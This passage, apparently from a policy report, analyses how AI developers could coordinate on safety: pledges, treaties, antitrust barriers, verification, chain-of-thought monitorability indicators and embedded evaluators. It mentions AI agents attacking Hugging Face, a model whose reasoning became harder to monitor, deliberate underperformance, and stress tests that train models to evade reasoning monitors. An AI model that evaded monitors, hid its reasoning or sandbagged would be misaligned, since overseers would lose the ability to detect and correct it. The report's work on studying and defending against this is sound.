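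A developer could separate the causes by training two models on the same data, one with recurrence and one without, until they performed equally well with written reasoning. If the recurrent model wrote much less, the architecture would be responsible. If both wrote equally little, and less than weaker models of the same design, greater capability would better explain the decline. Korbak was studying the cause of the decline in Astra-class models before OpenAI dismissed him. The company says it is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning and whether it can reverse the change in future training runs.

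## Agreements between developers and between states

A fairly modest agreement, such as the limits on architecture that Balesni had been working on, could be enough if every developer is willing to keep its models' reasoning readable as long as its rivals do. The same agreement would fail if each developer would rather abandon readable reasoning while its rivals keep it.

### What an agreement has to specify

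An agreement can change a developer's behaviour only if it settles what the developer must do, which developers it binds, how the others would notice a breach and what would follow one. A promise to "keep reasoning readable" doesn't settle what the developer must do, because a developer could send information through its model's layers twice and claim that the result was readable enough. Testers could at least take measurements to check a promise not to release any model that can do, without writing anything down, work that would take a human more than ten minutes.

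Vague aims have already hampered proposals to slow AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack plans that supporters do not hold, and supporters claim benefits that might never appear. An older example of vagueness is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the charter does not make clear which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. A rival could not tell whether OpenAI had broken this promise, and so would be unwise to rely on it.

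### Pledges, contracts and treaties

A developer makes a unilateral pledge when it promises to adopt a measure whatever its rivals do, and a conditional pledge when it promises to adopt the measure if they adopt it too. The parties to a binding contract can enforce the promise through a court or an agreed penalty. A treaty binds states, which must then impose its terms on their own developers.

The payoffs used earlier show how much each form can achieve. In both games, the developers get 3 each if both adopt and 1 each if both skip, and one that adopts alone gets 0. A developer that skips alone gets 2 in the assurance game and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

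A unilateral pledge that the rival believes is therefore enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma the rival exploits it.

A conditional pledge, to adopt a safety measure only if the rival does, is safer for the developer that makes it. If the rival skips the measure, the developer can skip it too and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. But if each developer waits for the other to begin, neither may ever start, so they also need to agree on a date. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the pledge fails because each developer gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

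A contract can change the payoffs by penalizing breaches. Suppose a developer that skips a measure it agreed to adopt faces a penalty *F* if the other party finds out, which happens with probability *q*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from skipping is then 4 − *qF* if the rival adopts and 1 − *qF* if the rival skips, while the payoffs from adopting are 3 and 0 respectively. Adopting is better in both cases when *qF* is above 1. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 if half of all breaches are discovered, and 20 if one in twenty is. Skipped interpretability audits could be closer to the second case because they leave little evidence.

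Smaller penalties can still help in the assurance game, where a developer should adopt if it thinks the chance that its rival will adopt is above (1 − *qF*)/2. An expected penalty (*qF*) of 0.5 lowers this threshold from one half to one quarter.

| Form | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | Enough if the rival believes it | Fails, because the rival gains by skipping |
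| Conditional pledge | Enough if both start together | Fails unless the game repeats and breaches are visible |
| Binding contract | Enough, and can rule out joint skipping | Enough if the expected penalty is above 1 |
| Treaty | Enough if each state trusts the other to enforce it | Enough only if breaking it costs a state more than it gains |

No court can reliably force states to comply with a treaty. If one side breaks it, the other usually retaliates or withdraws, so a treaty between governments works much like a conditional pledge. Within its own country, though, a government can fine a developer or stop its training runs.

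When there are more than two developers, one that doesn't join an agreement can undermine it for the rest. A contract can reduce this risk by taking effect only when every named developer has signed, so that signing early puts no developer at a disadvantage. Fudan University discusses a proposal based on the same idea, in which leading developers in several countries would pause at the same time, subject to effective verification.

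### From the July letter to the White House Accord

In July 2026, employees of several leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, especially where AI systems design their own successors. More than 1,200 people had signed by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said those he had spoken to did not want a pause. The statement concerns the speed of AI development rather than interpretability. Its signatories wanted governments to make a future agreement possible, but as employees they could not commit their companies to anything.

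Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer would give embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
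2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with other states, including China.

Amodei's proposal is mainly about the pace of AI development. He mentions interpretability, alignment and testing among the fields that would benefit from extra time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if developers used it well. The proposal, as reported, would not stop a developer from spending that time on other work.

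The second step is the closest to an agreement between rivals. Holland & Knight, a law firm, suggests it could take the form of checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into computer systems by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment tests before continuing. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. These limits are more concrete than a general promise to slow down, but he attached no numbers or penalties to them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are effective because serious government penalties back them up.

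Other chief executives replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. They favoured a slower pace in principle, but did not specify a limit or make any commitment on interpretability.

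Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader deal to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Lehane did not announce a joint commitment on interpretability.

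SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which has had deadlines since a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would set up an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to put minimum standards for internal controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

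A company could use interpretability to monitor alignment, but it could meet all of these milestones with behavioural tests alone. The Accord also does not limit the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that the race will continue. It sets no penalty for non-compliance. Each company hires its own auditor and has its own board check its compliance, so the Accord can build trust between rivals only if they believe each other's auditors and boards.

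| Attempt | Interpretability | Speed | Commitments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Not covered | Asks governments to prepare the means to slow down | None |
| Amodei's proposal | A use for the time gained | Proposes joint limits | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators |
| Replies to Amodei | Not covered | Support in principle | OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators |
| Talks between three developers | No announced commitment | Apparently not covered | None announced |
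| White House Accord | Optional | Not covered | Six companies accept voluntary controls and audits |

### Slowing down without an agreement

Developers have also slowed down on their own. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Anthropic also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls that decision expensive and admirable.

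These delays are better evidence of sincerity than the public statements from Davos, because the companies gave something up. They are also evidence that competition does not rule out all restraint. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that would accept a six-week delay might not accept one of six months.

It is too early to tell whether rivals will respond. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but that was before Anthropic announced its delay. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios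 report, notes that eleven weeks after the first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

Amodei no longer relies on voluntary action. He wrote in the second essay that only the law could ensure that every company complied. This makes sense if he thinks at least one competitor has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, because that competitor would gain by defecting while the others kept their pledges.

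### Sharing the prize

Developers could also agree to make winning less valuable. For example, under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled, each developer pledges to give away part of any extremely large profits.

The two-developer game gives a rough idea of how much developers would have to share. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that skips alone finishes 4 points ahead. Suppose both had promised that whichever finished ahead would give its rival a share *x* of that gap. A developer would then score 4 − 4*x* by skipping alone and 4*x* by adopting alone. If *x* is above one quarter, adopting is better whatever the rival does.

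A windfall clause sends the money to wider causes instead. If both developers value those causes half as much as their own profits, a developer that is alone in skipping gets 4 − 4*x* + 2*x* = 4 − 2*x*, and one that is alone in adopting gets 2*x*. The required share rises to one half, which investors would probably resist.

Compliance with a windfall clause depends on profits, which accountants can check much more easily than rivals can check whether an interpretability audit was thorough. The clause would still have to be binding before anyone knew who was going to win, since the winner would have a strong incentive to back out. It also doesn't reduce the other rewards of winning, such as political influence or military power. The clause doesn't require developers to do interpretability work or slow down, and helps only by weakening their incentive not to.

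### When a safety agreement restricts output

Competitors can break the law by cooperating, even for the sake of safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

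A joint slowdown risks the stricter treatment because it resembles an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow capability development with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the two very differently. If it found that the only purpose of the slowdown agreement was to restrict production, a safety justification would be unlikely to make the agreement lawful.

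A 1978 Supreme Court ruling may make it harder for developers to defend their agreements on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected the defence. One of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents courts from excusing harm to competition because of other benefits.

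The legal risk varies between safety measures. Sharing probe designs doesn't restrict any developer's output. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models in 2025, although Felstead suspects that they may have left out unreleased ones for fear of regulators. If the two companies agreed that each would hold back its next model for a six-week audit, they would be coordinating release dates. A joint ban on recurrent depth would be harder to classify because it could count as a technical safety standard but might also deny customers a cheaper or more capable product.

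Antitrust law is thus most permissive about cheap probes, which need no agreement, and least permissive about long audits, which may well need one.

Existing exceptions do not close this gap. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to permit temporary restrictions that are open to review and demonstrably reduce a specific risk.

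### The Buist lawsuit

The replies to Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the subscribers want damages and an order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates.

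The plaintiffs argue that the companies replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Much of their evidence is public, including the executives' statements of 12 September and the July letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evidence also includes Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

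A central question is whether those statements amount to an agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but he and Amodei announced no joint speed, date or limit. This vagueness makes their exchange weak as a safety agreement but could help them in court. No court had ruled on the allegations when Arab48 reported on them.

Even if the plaintiffs lose, the lawsuit could discourage conditional pledges. A company that publicly promises to wait if its rivals wait comes close to making an offer, and if a rival accepts, the next plaintiff will have better evidence of an agreement. Unilateral pledges are legally safer, but in a prisoner's dilemma they give rivals no reason to wait.

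### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Lehane said the three developers needed no waiver for their talks. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

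Antitrust officials were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's collection also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance.

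Part of this disagreement comes from people discussing different kinds of agreements. Lehane defended talks about safety, and Kanter discussed work on safety and security. Neither claimed that competitors may jointly set the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes the same distinction. The 2014 federal guidance on sharing cyber-threat information is a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates.

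A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which falls on the safer side of that line, would give AI companies a narrow exemption to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes the proposal, which lawmakers had reportedly added to the annual defence bill by mid-September. The exemption could help developers warn each other about a dangerous behaviour that an interpretability tool had uncovered. As described, it would not protect a promise to delay a release until they had fixed the behaviour.

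Developers that want more certainty about how antitrust law would apply to an agreed slowdown can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, in which the department explains how it would apply the law to that plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". To request a review, a company would have to write down exactly what it intended to agree to, which would also help make the agreement workable.

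### The cartel objection

Companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more, whether or not their product is dangerous. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established developers while rules stifled their smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He says large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

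The conflict of interest behind this objection is real. In the payoffs above, joint adoption makes both developers better off, but the table leaves out their customers, who may have to wait longer or pay more. An agreement benefits the public only if the harm it prevents outweighs what customers lose. Developers are poorly placed to judge this, since they gain from the agreement either way.

Supporters can reply that the danger can be real even if developers have a motive to form a cartel. If competition leads developers to skip audits, any remedy will have to restrain competition somewhere, but it should do so as little as possible. An agreement could cover only highly capable models, expire unless an independent body renewed it, and leave developers free to compete on price and for customers. A windfall clause would also help, because developers that gave away the extra profits would gain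 less from a needless slowdown. Sacks's point about fixed costs is strongest against rules that cover small models, although safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download and modify some of them.

The objection has less force against agreements on interpretability than against agreements on speed. Two developers that promise to audit their models, but remain free to release them afterward, still compete on price, quality and time. They would also have a reason to make their audits faster.

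### Whether restraint at home helps China

An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. President Trump, who rejected the September calls for a slowdown, has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei also opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

The counterargument is that a country with a lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to three quarters of its former speed, while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by three months a year and disappears after three years, by which time the United States is nine months behind its original schedule. Slowing more sharply would use up the lead sooner but still provide nine extra months, because in this simple case the extra time equals the length of the lead.

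According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but giving up the whole lead would provide at most one year. This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because they would also slow down if American developers did.

Export controls could lengthen the lead. Amodei favours restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, preventing the theft of models, and stopping rivals from training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If such measures slowed China to three quarters of its speed in the example, the United States could slow by the same amount and keep its nine-month lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the chip bills that Amodei endorses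 and thinks the American lead is longer than Amodei suggests.

Others doubt that any realistic lead would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree largely about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, which matters because a lead can provide a few extra months but only an agreement can provide ten years.

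Besides competition, Amodei opposes a pause because he believes that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely. Both reasons would remain if China stopped too. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his position depends on other countries.

Export controls can make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. In the model, that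 country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips, so controls may gain time but don't give China a reason to slow down.

### What the two governments could verify

The same article compares AI with earlier arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei suggests the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for limiting how fast AI improves itself. Satellites could count the missiles those agreements capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

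The difficulty of checking an agreement therefore depends on what it restricts:

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Sales records and counts inside data centres |
| Large training runs | Access to data centres and their computing records |
| Rate of self-improvement | An agreed measure of progress and access to unreleased models |
| Release without an interpretability audit | Access to the model, the audit and the release decision |

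A limit on chips or a halt in large training runs would be easier to start with, although each side must still be able to detect a breach before the cheater catches up. Such limits control the speed of development indirectly, but they would not make either country's developers use interpretability. A treaty that required interpretability would expose the models and methods that each side most wants to protect.

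On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments planned another exchange by November. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together, so that governments have the tools ready if they later decide to cooperate.

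The dialogue does not yet require either country to restrain its developers. It could still affect their choices if the two countries shared evidence from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Each would learn more about the danger from its own systems, and would reveal less than by opening a data centre to inspectors. In the Leuven model, greater fear of a catastrophe persuades the country that is behind to stop racing.

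## Disclosure and outside verification

A developer that would audit its models if its rivals did the same needs to know whether they do. Disclosure, meaning anything a developer publishes or shows to outsiders about its safety work, can assure rivals that they would not bear the safety tax alone. It can also discourage neglect, because customers, journalists and staff would hear about it, and it can give regulators evidence. Rivals need proof that the developer did the work, the public needs results it can compare between companies, and regulators need detailed records, which can stay confidential.

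### What a credible report changes

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer does better by adopting a safety measure when it puts the chance that its rival will adopt above one half. Suppose it starts at 40%, and an outside auditor then confirms that the rival has adopted the measure. The auditor confirms 90% of developers that adopt, but also wrongly confirms 10% of those that skip. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to

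(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

Adopting now has an expected payoff of 2.57 and skipping 1.86, so the developer adopts.

Now suppose the rival writes the report itself and nobody can check it. Developers that adopt the measure always publish such a report, but so do 80% of those that skip it, because they gain if the reader adopts. The report then raises the reader's estimate that the rival adopted from 40% to only 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.48), or about 45%, and the reader still skips. To change that decision, developers that adopted must be more than 1.5 times as likely to publish the report as those that skipped. A longer or more detailed report helps only if a developer that skipped the work would struggle to write it.

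Once verified reports are normal, the lack of one suggests that a rival has not done the work. With the same auditor, a developer that saw a 60% chance that its rival had done the work should lower that to about 14% if no confirmation arrives. Verification can therefore end cooperation that rested on trust, even when the rival did the work but the auditor failed to confirm it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance does not help, so disclosure has to work through reputation or the law.

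### Five indicators of monitorability

Davies and Bearman list five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on, and for each they propose an indicator that developers could report.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model produces a readable chain of thought and depends on it for complex reasoning. The first indicator is therefore outside access to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's architecture. Only qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, would get this access, because rivals could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Without this access, nobody outside the company can check the other four indicators.

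Naturalness measures whether a person can follow the text. A language model, calibrated against human ratings, grades each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues applied a similar scale, for legibility, to five reasoning models in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). On hard problems that the models had solved, average legibility was between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum. They also graded coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the answer. A model that writes three clear sentences and does the rest of its reasoning internally would score well on legibility and badly on coverage.

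Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. It can fail in different ways, so Davies and Bearman ask for several tests:

- Researchers add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. If it doesn't, the model may be justifying an answer it reached for another reason.
- They alter or remove part of the reasoning. If the model does just as well, it probably did not need that text.
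- They reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

Detection is measured by the share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses in standard tests. Developers would also have to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use.

Uplift is how much a monitor improves when it can read the model's chain of thought as well as see its actions. If a monitor caught 60% of sabotage attempts from actions alone and 85% with the reasoning too, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. A shrinking uplift could mean that the reasoning has become less useful or that monitoring of actions has improved.

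### How the indicators scored and what developers report

Davies and Bearman chose from 21 candidates. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers would be to agree to it. They then audited what the three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

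| Indicator | Points out of 25 | Disclosure by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to reasoning; architecture details | 22; 17 | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | 18 | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness (three tests) | 19 to 20 | Partial at all three |
| Detection | 19 | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | 16 | Full at all three |

The scores are rough. One author assigned them, another reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented. The scale defines only its lowest and highest values. Davies and Bearman also picked the best candidates for each condition instead of the highest scores overall. Naturalness tied with a measure of coverage and verbosity, and they preferred naturalness because it measures readability more directly. The drawback is that a legibility score could entirely miss the effect of shorter chains of thought, which OpenAI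 found caused most of Astra's lower monitorability.

Some of the most useful facts are the hardest to verify. For example, information about how strongly training rewards or penalises the content of the chain of thought scored 12 points overall, with the maximum for informativeness and the minimum for verifiability. A rival would want this information but would have to trust the developer's account.

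Davies and Bearman argue that developers can feasibly report the full set of indicators because at least one developer has reported on each. The audit supports this well for uplift, but every developer's disclosure on the other four indicators was only partial. Typically, it covered a single domain, appeared in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The uplift figures are also hard to compare because the companies use different tasks and metrics.

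### Checking architecture without revealing it

The indicators describe models that a developer has already built. A week after Astra's release, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which would give earlier warning. Redwood wants developers to report their models' "opaque serial depth", which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as a written chain of thought.

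If we simplify by counting each layer as one step, a 100-layer model that writes a readable token after every pass has an opaque serial depth of 100. If it goes through its layers twice before each token, the depth is 200. If it feeds its internal numbers back through 50 passes before writing anything, the depth is 5,000, and it could do far more hidden planning. Depth is the maximum an architecture allows, so a model may not use all of it.

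Reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. A developer can drop a prototype more easily than a finished product, and its rivals would learn about a change of direction before the resulting product reached the market. Outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The developer could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth.

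Redwood also asks for regular stress tests, perhaps every six months. Researchers would tell a model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. They would start with a simple prompt, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor, partly in case the model had been deliberately underperforming. Developers would also publish a policy stating which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear one, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. With such a policy, outsiders could have compared Astra with a limit set in advance.

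Interviews work only if employees feel free to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Measuring depth can also miss some hidden communication between agents that share internal memory, so Redwood suggests that developers describe shared memory separately.

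### What a report on interpretability would contain

A comparable report on interpretability would have to state which tools the developer used, at what stage, what they missed and whether a finding changed a decision. An entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Which tools? | A probe for awareness of being tested, and circuit tracing for 12 flagged actions |
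| At what stage? | Weekly during reinforcement learning, and on the exact version released |
| What did they miss? | Six of 20 flaws that a separate team had planted; behavioural tests alone missed nine |
| Did a finding change a decision? | The developer retrained the model for nine days and repeated the audit |

The figures on missed flaws serve as two of Davies and Bearman's indicators. They show how much the whole audit missed, and that the interpretability tools found three flaws that behavioural tests did not. Without such figures, a developer could truthfully report that its tools found no problems even if they could not have found any. The stage at which a model is audited matters because later training can change the model.

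The last question is the most informative and the easiest to answer misleadingly, since a developer could list trivial changes. The developer could make its answer more credible by telling an evaluator before the audit which results would delay the release. If the audit then found no problems and the release went ahead on time, rivals would still know that a bad result would have delayed it, provided they trusted the developer to keep to its plan.

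### Embedded evaluators

An outsider who tests only the finished model cannot answer most of these questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened during development. The danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of scheming, has an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But testing a finished model could not have prevented an attack that took place months earlier.

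Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit such evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Public disagreement of this kind gives rivals more reason to trust METR's approval when it does approve.

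Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

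OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
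| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

These terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds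 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Altman has not met his pledge.

An outside evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, and it may report that OpenAI refused. Transluce will disclose which of its requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, so rivals will learn little from Transluce about the unreleased models they most worry about.

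Evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task centres on interpretability. Its role also looks the least like an independent assessment, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Goodfire's work could still increase adoption, because OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements. To assure rivals, Goodfire would also need to report when OpenAI disregarded a finding.

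### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise those assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Officials can use these summaries as evidence, but rivals aren't reassured by them because they don't see them.

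New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's law, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

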